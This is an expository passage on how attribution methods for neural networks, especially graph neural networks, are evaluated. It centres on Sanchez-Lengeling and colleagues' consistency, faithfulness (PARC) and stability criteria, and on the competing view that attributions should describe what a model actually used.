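# Consistency and faithfulness as tests of attribution methods in neural networks

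## How attribution methods work and how they are scored

An attribution method scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to a neural network's prediction. The resulting attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input feature, such as a pixel in a photograph, a word in a sentence or an atom in a molecule. Software usually displays the numbers as a heatmap over the input. Dozens of methods exist, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction fell below 0.5. Users therefore need a way to tell good attributions from bad ones. *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, by Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020), proposed that a good method should score well on every high-performing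 version of a model (consistency) and that its accuracy should rise and fall with the model's accuracy (faithfulness).

### What people use attributions for

Attribution methods can help debug a network. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) computed attributions for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical scores even though they had different neighbours, which made no chemical sense. The team traced this to a flaw in the architecture. The network never fully combined information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so any two atoms of the same type with the same numbers and types of bonds contributed identically.

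Attributions can also expose a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the data without determining it. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, trained an image network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from a search engine. It did well on other pictures from the same search but reached only 82% accuracy on the test images. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. Men appeared in 78% of the doctor pictures and women in 93% of the nurse pictures, so the network had learned to sort people largely by gender. After the team added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, keeping its size the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%.

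Scientists also hope to learn from the scores. Networks can predict which molecules bind to a protein, and McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, asked whether attributions could show chemists which fragments of a molecule are responsible. This has worked on a modest scale for text. Sundararajan and colleagues attributed the predictions of a network that guesses what type of answer a question calls for, and found that the phrase "total number" signals a numeric answer, a rule they could reuse elsewhere. In the same heatmaps, they also found a shortcut in which the name "charles" triggered yes/no answers.

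These uses have somewhat different goals. A developer looking for shortcuts wants to see the network's wrong reasons, while a chemist wants to know what actually causes binding and has little interest in the network's mistakes.

### Integrated Gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient. For a network that computes a function F, the gradient with respect to feature xᵢ is the slope of F, or how fast the output changes when xᵢ changes by a tiny amount. In a linear model, the slope is the feature's coefficient, and the coefficient times the feature's value is exactly what the feature adds to the output. Deep networks are not linear, so the slope at one point can be a poor guide to how much each feature contributed to the output.

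Integrated Gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, deals with this by measuring the slope at many points. The user picks a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. IG then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input x and adds up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

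Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, a sum over a finite number of steps approximates the integral.

The IG scores sum to the change in output, F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. To prove this, let g(α) be the network's output at position α on the path. By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the gradient for xᵢ at that position. Integrating the slope from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′), and integrating the sum term by term gives the IG scores. Completeness means that the scores are in the same units as the output, so a score of 0.3 accounts for a change of 0.3 in the output. It also provides a check on the computation, because if the scores do not add up to the change in output, the sum that approximates the integral needs more steps.

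The function F = x₁·x₂ shows how integrated gradients (IG) differs from using a plain gradient. With input (1,1) and baseline (0,0), every point on the path has the form (α, α). The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals α on the path, and the integral of α from 0 to 1 is 1/2, so x₁ gets a score of 1/2. By symmetry, x₂ also gets 1/2. The scores sum to 1, which matches the rise in output from 0 to 1. Multiplying the gradient at (1,1) by the input instead gives each feature a score of 1, for a total of 2. Each of these scores equals the drop in output when that feature alone is set to zero, but they cannot be shares of the output because they sum to more than it. IG's scores also depend on the baseline. As Sarpong and Commey note, IG gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂ when the baseline is (1,0).

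The plain gradient fails more badly where a function saturates, or levels off. Let F = min(x, 1), with baseline 0 and input x = 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so both the gradient and gradient times input give a score of 0 to the only feature. Along the IG path, x = 2α, so the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, and its integral over α is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in output. Flat stretches like this are common in real networks, which consist largely of rectified linear units (ReLUs), units that pass on positive values and output zero otherwise.

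Sundararajan and colleagues generalized this example into an axiom, a property they think every attribution method should have. *Sensitivity* requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. The plain gradient violates this axiom. IG satisfies it because, when only one feature has changed, completeness requires that feature's score to equal the whole change in output. A companion axiom requires a score of zero for any feature the function does not depend on.

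*Implementation invariance* requires that two networks that give the same output for every possible input also receive the same attributions, even if they compute that output differently. IG satisfies this axiom because it uses only the gradients of the function. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the output score back through the network layer by layer, violate it because they replace gradients with finite differences. The chain rule does not hold for finite differences in general, so the result can depend on the intermediate steps. Two networks with equal accuracy on a test set usually still differ on other inputs, so the axiom does not constrain how their attributions compare.

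The axioms do not determine a unique attribution, even for a single function. IG is the only method that integrates along a single path and treats interchangeable features alike, but methods that average over several paths can satisfy the same requirements. For min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1,3) with baseline (0,0), IG credits x₁ with the entire output because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over every order, gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective". The axioms all relate the scores to the function F, and none depends on whether F predicts the right label.

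### Other attribution methods

*Gradient times input* multiplies each feature's value by its gradient at the input. It is equivalent to IG with a zero baseline and a single step. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to detect DNA sequences that contain two particular patterns. In the sequence they plot, gradient times input missed one of the patterns, while DeepLIFT found both.

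*SmoothGrad* adds random noise to the input many times, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy and averages the maps. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) introduced it to reduce the speckle in raw gradient maps, which appears because the gradients of image networks can fluctuate sharply between pictures that look identical to a person. They judged the improvement by eye because they had no ground truth to compare against.

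*Class activation mapping* (CAM) works on image networks in which the last convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps, a pooling step averages each map to one number, and a final linear layer weights those numbers to score each class. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, apply the same weights to the maps before the averaging, which gives every location its own score. The location scores add up to the class score, apart from a constant factor due to averaging, so the attribution comes more or less directly from the prediction.

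*Grad-CAM* removes CAM's restriction on network design. Selvaraju and colleagues replace the final layer's weights with the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map, averaged over locations, and keep only the positive part of the weighted sum of feature maps. On a network that meets CAM's requirements, the weights are the same as CAM's.

### Graph neural networks

Much of the evidence on consistency and faithfulness comes from graph neural networks (GNNs), which take as input a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Each node starts with a list of features, such as atom type. In every layer, each node receives messages from its neighbours and updates its state, so after three layers an atom's state can reflect atoms three bonds away. A readout step then turns the final states into a prediction. The four types of GNN relevant here differ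 in what goes into the messages. In a graph convolutional network (GCN), the messages carry only the states of the nodes. A message passing neural network (MPNN), the design of *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017), also uses information about the edges, such as whether a bond is single or double. A graph attention network (GAT), from *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017), learns to weight some neighbours more heavily than others. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) describes Graph Nets, which add a global state, a list of numbers for the whole graph that helps update the edges and nodes and is updated along with them.

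The attribution methods need only small changes to work on molecular graphs. Since the scores should refer to atoms, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues split each bond's score equally between the two atoms it joins. Their baseline for IG is a graph with the same shape as the molecule but an "unspecified" type for every atom and bond. CAM applies the final weights to each atom's state in the last layer, and Grad-CAM multiplies the atom states in a chosen layer by their gradients. For GATs, the attention weights themselves can also be used as the attribution.

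### Ground truth from synthetic tasks

Marking an attribution right or wrong requires a ground truth, meaning the input features that determine the label. For photographs, people usually draw boxes around objects, which costs money and may not give the right answer. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf. IG gives some of the credit to the leaf, which is outside the butterfly's outline but could well help identify the species.

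Molecular datasets can be labeled without human annotators, because a researcher can invent the rule that produces the labels. McCloskey and colleagues took real molecules from the public database ZINC and wrote 16 rules from ten chemical fragments, with up to four fragments per rule. Under one rule, a molecule "binds" if it contains both a fluoride and a carbonyl group. Standard chemistry software finds the fragments in each molecule, which gives both the label and the atoms responsible for it, so thousands of examples can be produced with little effort. For each rule, the team balanced the dataset across every combination of fragments. For a rule with two fragments A and B, they used 1,200 molecules with both, 1,200 with only A, 1,200 with only B and 1,200 with neither, and held out about a tenth of them for testing. Balancing lowers the risk that one fragment serves as a proxy for the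 other, though it cannot remove every accidental correlation between the fragments and the rest of the molecule.

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues reused four such tasks and added one in which the network predicts a number, the output of the Crippen model. This old chemistry formula estimates how a substance divides between water and octanol (a measure of solubility) by giving a fixed weight to each type of atom. The ground truth for this task is a weight for every atom instead of a yes or no.

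### Two ways to score an attribution

For yes-or-no ground truth, the usual metric is the attribution AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If every atom inside the ground-truth fragment, or motif, is paired with every atom outside it, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the motif atom has the higher attribution score, with ties counting half.

Suppose a molecule has two motif atoms, scored 0.9 and 0.4, and three other atoms, scored 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a motif atom with a non-motif atom. The motif atom at 0.9 scores higher than all three non-motif atoms. The one at 0.4 scores higher than those at 0.2 and 0.1 but lower than the one at 0.5. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the attribution AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect ordering gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. The attribution AUROC for a model is the mean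 over the molecules in the test set. It is separate from the model's own AUROC, which measures how well the network predicts the labels.

When a rule forbids a fragment, McCloskey and colleagues flip the signs of the atoms' scores before evaluating them, because the forbidden atoms should count against binding. When a molecule contains the fragment twice, they accept the first copy, the second or both as correct and keep the highest result, because one copy would have been enough for the label.

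The attribution AUROC depends only on the order of the atoms' scores, so it ignores their sizes. In one of McCloskey and colleagues' examples, the rule calls for a phenyl group, a ring of six carbon atoms. The six atoms receive scores of 0.29, 0.29, 0.28, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.07, and the highest score among the remaining atoms is 0.03. The attribution AUROC is a perfect 1.0, even though some atoms in the ring receive about four times as much credit as others. The measure also doesn't reward completeness, since doubling every score leaves it unchanged.

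Where the ground truth is a set of numbers, as in the solubility task, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues use Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Variants of the formula handle ties differently. The result is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones.

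Tau can compare whole models as well as atoms. Suppose four networks have predictive accuracies of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and their attributions have AUROCs of 0.55, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.80, respectively. In five of the six pairs of networks, the more accurate network also gives better attributions. The order is reversed for the middle two, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

There is some early evidence that people can see such a relation. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 online workers heatmaps from two image networks, one more accurate than the other (a mean average precision of 79 against 69). They used only pictures that both networks had classified correctly. Going by the heatmaps alone, the workers tended to rate the more accurate network as more reliable, with an average score of 1.27 on a scale from −2 to 2. The study compared only two networks, and their designs differed, so something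 other than accuracy may explain the ratings. The workers also had no ground truth, so they could judge only which heatmap looked more sensible.

For the synthetic molecules, the ground truth lists the atoms that determine the label, but a network may predict the right label from other atoms. A low attribution AUROC can therefore occur because the network never learned the rule or because the attribution method misrepresents what the network learned. This leaves open whether the score should rise as the model improves.

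## The proposal that good attributions hold across models and improve with accuracy

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues base their case for consistency and faithfulness on credibility. A chemist who uses a network to search for drugs needs some reason to trust its output. A heatmap that highlights the right atoms can provide one, but only if the method that produced it is reliable. The team therefore counts a method as good if it scores well on four requirements: accuracy, consistency, faithfulness and stability.

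### Where the criteria come from

The terms go back to the 1990s, when researchers tried to explain neural networks by extracting if-then rules from them. *Rule Extraction* (Zhi-Hua Zhou, 2004) describes the standard way of judging such rules, which Andrews and colleagues published in 1995. Fidelity was the share of test examples on which the rules and the network gave the same answer, and accuracy was the share on which the rules gave the correct answer. Rules were consistent if different training sessions produced rules that classified the test examples the same way, and comprehensible if they were few and short.

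Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec (2018), in *Perturbation-Based Explanations of Prediction Models*, drew up a longer list for explanations of any predictive model, and Sanchez-Lengeling's team took their four criteria from it. They chose the ones that they could measure without human judgment and that concern attribution in particular, which left out comprehensibility, for example. *Properties of Explanations*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook, goes through the 2018 list. Each of the four terms changed somewhat when the team applied it to atom scores:

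| Criterion | Explanations in general (2018) | Attributions on graphs (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The explanation predicts unseen data well | The attribution matches the ground truth |
| Fidelity (2018) or faithfulness (2020) | The explanation approximates the model's predictions | Attribution accuracy rises and falls with predictive accuracy |
| Consistency | Models with similar predictions on the same task get similar explanations | Attribution accuracy varies little across high-performing models with different hyperparameters |
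| Stability | Similar inputs get similar explanations | Attribution accuracy barely changes after a small edit to the graph that affects neither the label nor the prediction |

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues present their faithfulness as the same concept as fidelity, but the two measure different things. Fidelity measures how often rules extracted from a network agree with the network's predictions. It can't be computed for a list of atom scores, because the scores make no predictions. The team instead compares the network's accuracy at predicting labels with the attribution's accuracy at finding the ground truth. "Tracking faithfulness" is a clearer name for this, because faithfulness more commonly means that an attribution shows what the model actually used, right or wrong.

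The definition of consistency also changed. The older version compares the explanations with each other, while the 2020 version compares only their accuracies. Two attributions can be equally accurate and still disagree. For example, in a molecule with two motif atoms and three other atoms, one attribution might rank a non-motif nitrogen above one of the motif atoms, and another might do the same with a non-motif chlorine. If these are their only errors, both have an attribution AUROC of 5/6.

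### Why accuracy should carry over

Rule extraction offers the cleanest argument for tracking. Suppose that a set of rules agrees with its network on 98% of the test examples. Since their answers differ on only 2% of the examples, their accuracies can differ by at most two percentage points. In general, the definitions of fidelity and accuracy imply that

|accuracy of the rules − accuracy of the network| ≤ 1 − fidelity

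If someone damages the network and its accuracy falls from 95% to 70%, new rules with 98% fidelity must be between 68% and 72% accurate. Rules that stayed at 95% would be better for classifying new cases, but Zhou points out that rules more accurate than the network cannot be used to explain how it works.

The link with accuracy is looser for attributions, because no inequality rules out a network that predicts the right label from the wrong atoms. Robnik-Šikonja (2018), in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, treats the correctness of an explanation as independent of the correctness of the prediction, but reports that in practice more accurate models have produced better explanations.

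An example from the same article helps to explain why. An input has four binary features, one of which is irrelevant. The class is 1 if an odd number of the other three equal 1. A method called EXPLAIN hides one feature at a time and records how far the predicted probability of the class drops. With a perfect model, hiding any of the three relevant features lowers the probability from 1 to 0.5, so each gets a score of 0.5, while the irrelevant feature gets 0. These scores match the ground truth exactly.

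A second model has learned nothing and gives every input a probability of 0.5. Hiding a feature doesn't change this probability, so all four scores are 0 and the relevant features no longer stand out. EXPLAIN has described both models correctly, but its attribution accuracy has dropped from perfect to chance, as has the accuracy of the predictions. Between these extremes, as Robnik-Šikonja notes, errors in a model's probabilities become errors in the scores.

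There is also a practical argument for tracking, since Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues want attributions to help people understand networks that work and debug networks that don't. For debugging, the heatmap has to change when the network breaks. On a task where the label depends on benzene, a program that ignored the network and highlighted every benzene ring would have an attribution AUROC of 1 for every network, making it perfectly accurate and perfectly consistent. It would also be useless to a developer, because it would produce the same heatmap for a trained network and an untrained one. A tracking test would detect this, because the program's attribution accuracy would stay at 1 while the network's accuracy fell to chance.

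### Consistency across high-performing networks

To measure consistency, the team tried 195 hyperparameter configurations for every combination of architecture, attribution method and task. They ranked the configurations by average accuracy on held-out test data over four random seeds and kept the top 10%, or about 20, all with a predictive performance above 95%. They then computed the mean and variance of the attribution accuracy within this group.

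They also trained the networks to give positive and negative labels similar probabilities on IG's baseline. For 20% of the positive molecules, they added a blank copy to the training data and randomly labeled it positive or negative.

Only the best networks are compared because they have probably all learned the rule. If a method finds the right fragment in one of them and misses it in another, the method is probably at fault. This inconsistency also matters to users. On a real problem there is no ground truth for the attributions, so a chemist has to choose a network by its predictive accuracy, and the top networks are nearly tied. Suppose one method has attribution AUROCs of 0.93, 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96 on four such networks (a standard deviation of about 0.01), and another has 0.99, 0.72, 0.97 and 0.81 (about 0.11). The second method has the best single result, but the chemist can't tell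 which network produced it.

An accurate network may not have learned the rule, at least for the solubility task. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues concede that a network could predict solubility without using a fixed weight for each type of atom, but they take its high accuracy as a sign that it has learned those weights. A reviewer asked why the attribution scores on this task were low for every method and architecture, but the team's reply did not address the question.

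CAM and IG had the highest attribution accuracy across tasks and architectures, and the difference was statistically significant in 90% of the pairwise comparisons after correcting for multiple comparisons. They also varied least between configurations, but only 37.5% of those comparisons were significant, even with the erratic Graph Nets excluded. The evidence that they are more accurate is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they are more consistent.

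The methods may differ in consistency even where the difference is not significant, because differences in variance are hard to detect in small samples. With about 20 networks in each group, one variance has to be roughly two and a half times the other for a standard test to detect the difference, and correcting for multiple tests raises that threshold. CAM and IG may also look consistent partly because they are accurate, since an AUROC cannot exceed 1 and a method close to that maximum has little room to vary.

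In two controls, random atom scores had poor accuracy, as expected, and attributions from untrained networks with random weights were no better than random on average. Consistency is worth little by itself, because random scores have an average AUROC of about 0.5 on every network and so are very consistent even though they carry no information.

GCNs had the highest mean attribution accuracy of the architectures, although only 31.7% of the comparisons were significant. Accuracy for Graph Nets varied widely for all methods and tasks. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues suggest two reasons. Graph Nets have many parameters, and large networks that start from different random weights can learn quite different functions. They also have a global state, which may hold information about the fragment that would otherwise stay with the individual atoms. The atom scores do not cover this state.

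If different Graph Nets compute different functions, though, their attributions should differ too. *Properties of Explanations* warns that high consistency is undesirable when two models reach similar predictions from different features. The spread for Graph Nets could therefore reflect differences between the networks as well as weaknesses in the methods.

### PARC, a measure of tracking

To test whether attributions improve with predictive accuracy, the team needs networks of different quality, so they deliberately damage the training data by increasing amounts and train a network on each version. For each network, they measure its predictive accuracy on the test set and the accuracy of its attributions. The performance-attribution relative correlation (PARC) is Kendall's tau between these two sets of measurements.

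Here is an invented series of five networks, from the most damaged to the least:

| Network | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive accuracy | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Attribution accuracy | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The five networks form ten pairs, and in nine of them the better predictor also has the more accurate attributions. In the tenth, C predicts much better than B but has slightly less accurate attributions (0.60 against 0.61). PARC is therefore (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. If attribution accuracy were unrelated to how well a network predicts, all 120 possible orders of the five attribution scores would be equally likely. Only five of them give a PARC of 0.8 or more, so a result this high would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

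PARC depends only on order, so the reversal of B and C lowers it by the same amount whether the gap is 0.01 or 0.30. The size of the improvement doesn't matter either. A method whose attribution AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.54 over the series, without any reversals, would have a perfect PARC of 1 even though its heatmaps were close to random throughout. The program that highlights every benzene ring would have a PARC of 0 because its attribution accuracy never changes. A user needs both a high PARC and a high attribution accuracy, because they rule out different kinds of bad method.

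Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues compare PARC to reliability plots, which forecasters use to check, for example, whether it rains on 70% of the days they gave a 70% chance of rain. Each point in a reliability plot represents a group of predictions from one model, whereas each point in a PARC calculation represents an entire model, trained at one level of damage.

### Networks trained on shuffled labels

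In one experiment, the team damages the training set by shuffling the labels within a share of it, from 0% to 100%. Some molecules get their original label back by chance, so if half of the molecules are positive, shuffling 40% of the set leaves about 20% of all labels wrong. The team then trains a new network on the damaged data and evaluates its predictions and attributions on the test set. At 100%, the labels carry no information about the molecules, so the network cannot learn the rule. An attribution method that still found the right fragment would have to be using something other than what the network had learned.

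The team ran the experiment eight times. For GCNs, MPNNs and GATs, CAM had the highest PARC on every task. Excluding Graph Nets, 94% of the comparisons between CAM and other methods were significant. For GCNs on the benzene task, for example, CAM's attribution accuracy rose with predictive accuracy, while the accuracy of gradient times input showed no such relation. The team noticed more broadly that methods with a direct link to the predicted label, such as CAM, did better.

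PARC also tended to be higher for GCNs and MPNNs than for the other architectures, but only 23.3% of those comparisons were significant. Graph Nets were again erratic. The relation between prediction and attribution and the best method both changed from task to task. As a control, the team computed the PARC of random atom scores, which are unrelated to the network and so should show no tracking beyond chance.

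This is good evidence that CAM can distinguish a network that has learned the rule from one that has not, but weaker evidence about smaller differences. The damaged networks range from working to useless, and a strong correlation over that range is compatible with no correlation between, say, 96% and 99% accuracy. Developers choosing between several good networks are usually comparing them within the narrower range.

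### A planted shortcut

Shuffled labels make a network worse overall. In a more targeted experiment, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues trained networks to learn a specific shortcut and checked whether the attributions revealed it.

The network's task is to detect a fragment P. Half of the training molecules are negative and contain neither P nor a second fragment, Q. The other half are positive and contain P. To plant the shortcut, the team replaces more and more of the positive molecules with ones that also contain Q. With 1,000 training molecules, for example, the 500 positives might start with P alone, then become 250 with P alone and 250 with both, and finally 500 with both. Every label is still correct, because every positive molecule contains P. But once all the positives contain both fragments, Q predicts the labels as well as P does, and nothing in the data favors using one over the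 other.

As the share of molecules with both fragments grew, the networks got worse at identifying P in molecules without Q. At the same time, they went from chance to high accuracy at predicting whether P and Q were both present, although they hadn't been trained to do that. The team uses this second accuracy as the predictive accuracy in the PARC calculation. The ground truth for the attributions is now the atoms of both fragments. A method gets a high PARC if it highlights P and Q more accurately as the network gets better at detecting the combination.

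The team describes the test molecules in two ways. In the main text, all of them contain P, with or without Q. In a figure caption, the test sets also include molecules with neither fragment. Performance starts at chance, which fits the main text better. A network that relies only on P cannot distinguish a molecule with both fragments from one with P alone, but could easily distinguish it from one with neither.

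The team repeated the experiment ten times on each of five new tasks, which used different pairs of fragments. CAM and IG had high PARC scores across fragments and architectures, and 48.8% of the comparisons were significant when Graph Nets were again excluded. For Graph Nets, the best method depended on the task.

Tracking may favour methods that find the chemically correct atoms regardless of what the network does. The experiment answers this worry by requiring the attribution to point to Q, an irrelevant fragment that the network has come to depend on. The team wrote that the method should reveal why the model was "right for the wrong reasons". One reviewer called this test of faithfulness "novel and convincing" and hoped that other fields would adopt it.

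The proposal assumes that the networks end up using both fragments. Suppose that P and Q have the same number of atoms, and that a network uses only P. A correct attribution gives high scores to P's atoms and zero to everything else. P's atoms then score higher than the atoms outside the two fragments, and Q's atoms tie with them, so the attribution AUROC for the combined fragments is 0.75. A correct attribution has an AUROC of 1 if the network uses both fragments, and 0.75 again if it uses only Q. For a series of networks that moved all the way from P to Q, a method that always gives correct attributions could therefore have a low PARC. On the GCN that the team plots, CAM's attribution accuracy rose with the network's accuracy, which suggests that the network did end up using both fragments, but the experiment has no independent check on this.

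### Stability and the recommended methods

To test stability, the team took 40 test molecules from each of four classification tasks and made ten slightly altered versions of each, 1,600 in all. The alterations preserved the ground-truth atoms, the true label and the predicted label. Every method's attribution accuracy stayed the same on average. CAM's accuracy fluctuated least around that average, and 71.7% of the comparisons were significant. On Graph Nets, the accuracy of all methods fluctuated a good deal.

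Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues conclude that people who care about attributions should use CAM with a GCN. If the architecture rules out CAM, they recommend IG with enough steps along its path, followed by Grad-CAM as the third choice. More generally, they found that simpler networks had better attributions.

Attention weights did poorly, and most of the other methods also scored lower on GATs than on other networks. The team cautions that they had tried only one way of turning attention into an attribution, which was to average the weights over the layers. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Interpretations* (2024) criticizes this averaging. The same line of work has since produced a calculation that follows how information flows through the layers, and its scores are far more accurate than the average. The poor result in 2020 is therefore stronger evidence against averaging than against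 attention in general.

The team released their code, datasets and result files, and a notebook that reproduces the published results. The code was last updated in March 2021, according to its Ecosyste.ms index entry, *google-research/graph-attribution*.

### When attribution and prediction came apart

Two observations in the same study count against the proposal that attributions improve with predictive accuracy. Attribution accuracy declined in the later epochs (passes through the training data), and the timing of the decline was unrelated to how well the network generalized. The decline occurred even without overfitting, so it could not be detected from the network's predictions on new molecules. Regularization, which constrains a network to keep it from fitting noise, also changed attribution accuracy on some tasks independently of predictive performance.

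Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues call these observations anecdotes and did not investigate them in detail. A reviewer asked for a possible reason for the late decline, but the team's reply did not offer one. One possible explanation is that the network gradually shifts to other atoms that predict the label equally well, so the attributions should change. Another is that it continues to use the fragment but computes with it in a way that gradients and activations describe less well, which would mean the attribution methods are failing.

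Predictive accuracy is not enough to determine attribution accuracy. In the late epochs, attributions got worse after the network had learned the rule, while it still predicted well. The experiments with damaged data could not have uncovered this because they changed only the training data, and attributions got worse in them because the network had less of the rule to learn. A developer who trains for longer than necessary because the test score is holding steady could lose attribution accuracy without noticing.

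### The reviewers' objections

Two of the four NeurIPS reviewers of Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues' paper objected that nearly all of the data consisted of molecules, so the conclusions might not hold for other graphs. The team replied that the tasks are more general than they look, because each one amounts to detecting a logical combination of subgraphs, and the networks receive very little chemical information, only a type for each atom and bond.

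They also added three artificial tasks in which the network has to identify the role of individual nodes. In the first, small motifs of five nodes are attached to a large random graph, and the network has to predict which position in a motif, if any, a node occupies. The second attaches three-by-three grids to a branching tree. The third joins two of the random graphs and gives the nodes features that depend on which half they belong to.

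These additions partly support the objection. Grad-CAM, rather than CAM or IG, performed best on graphs that contain only information about which nodes are connected, so the ranking of methods depends on the kind of graph. One reviewer was still unconvinced after the reply, noting that social networks, for instance, differ from molecules in scale.

Reviewers also objected to the choice of methods. One wanted the paper to include GNNExplainer, a well-known method designed for graph networks, as well as GATs and attention. The published version includes GATs and attention but not GNNExplainer. Another reviewer thought most of the methods were out of date, since CAM was already four years old. The team replied that they too had been surprised by how well the older methods did. Another concern was that splitting each bond's score equally between its two atoms might misstate what each atom contributes.

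The reviewer request with the largest effect was for statistical tests. In response, the team tested all of their main comparisons and reported the share that reached significance in the published paper. These results show that the case for CAM and IG as the most consistent methods is thin.

The same reviewer thought that PARC closely resembled an earlier measure of faithfulness, from a 2018 paper by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, and asked why the team had not adapted tests from image recognition. Those tests remove the highest-scoring parts of an input and measure how much the prediction changes, so they need no ground truth. The team replied that they had designed PARC to avoid such removals because they don't work on graphs. Taking an atom out of a molecule creates a different molecule, and blanking out the atom's features leaves its bonds, which still carry information about the label.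 The resemblance is limited, because removal tests compare an attribution with the behaviour of one network, whether or not its predictions are correct, while PARC compares it with the ground truth and measures how the result changes across networks.

The hardest question was why these four criteria are the right ones. The reviewer asked why the team had left out the rest of Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec's list, and whether the four were necessary or sufficient for a good attribution. The team answered that they had picked the qualities they could measure rigorously with a known ground truth. Of the others, some require human judges, some apply to explanations in general, and attribution already covers the rest implicitly. This explains why the four criteria are convenient to measure, but gives no reason to think a good attribution must satisfy them. The reviewer raised the question again after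 the reply and left the rating unchanged. A second reviewer, who had praised the shortcut experiment, lowered the paper's rating from 7 to 6 because the reply had not dealt with the main concerns.

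## The view that an attribution should describe the model, right or wrong

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues judge an attribution by whether it finds the atoms that determine the label. Many other researchers think an attribution should show which parts of the input the network used, whether or not the network was right to use them. On this view, if a network detects pneumonia by reading a hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray, the correct attribution highlights the stamp. An attribution that highlighted the diseased part of the lung would be wrong, even though a doctor would find it more convincing.

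Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg set out this view in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They define the faithfulness of an explanation as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, and its plausibility as how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either quality without the other. They therefore argue that researchers measuring faithfulness should not ask people to rate the explanations, because people do not know how the model reached its answer. They also argue against comparing explanations with human labels, because the labels reflect what the model ought to have done, and a wrong prediction needs a faithful explanation as much as a right one does.

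By these rules, the attribution AUROC does not measure faithfulness, even when the ground truth comes from a chemical rule instead of a human annotator. According to *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, it is not always clear that the model used the ground truth in its decision. *Zorro* (2021) compares collecting the true explanation of a prediction to asking the trained model what it was thinking.

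### True to the model or true to the data

Hugh Chen and colleagues showed in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice in their title affects even how one defines an attribution. They studied Shapley values, which are calculated by revealing an input's features one at a time, in every possible order, and crediting each feature with its average effect on the expected output. The features still hidden must be filled in, either independently of the known features or with values that usually accompany them.

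Suppose F = x₁, and a second feature x₂ always equals x₁. Both average 0 over the data and equal 1 in the input being explained. With independent filling, revealing x₁ raises the expected output from 0 to 1 and revealing x₂ does nothing, so the scores are 1 and 0. With conditional filling, revealing x₂ also determines x₁. Whichever feature is revealed first then gets all the credit, so each scores 1/2 when averaged over the two orders.

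Chen and colleagues call the first result true to the model, since the function never uses x₂, and the second true to the data. They recommend choosing between the two according to what the explanation is for. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would change the bank's score, and changing x₂ would not change it. A biologist looking for genes linked to a disease may prefer to spread the credit over correlated genes, because which of them the model uses can be arbitrary. IG is true to the model in this sense, since it gives a score of zero to any feature that the function ignores.

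### Five pitfalls of comparing with ground truth

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) applied the argument to graph networks in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. In benchmarks for graph explanations, researchers often plant a small motif, such as a five-node "house", in a random graph and expect a good method to highlight the motif. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a review of explanation methods, summarizes the pitfalls that Faber and colleagues found in this practice.

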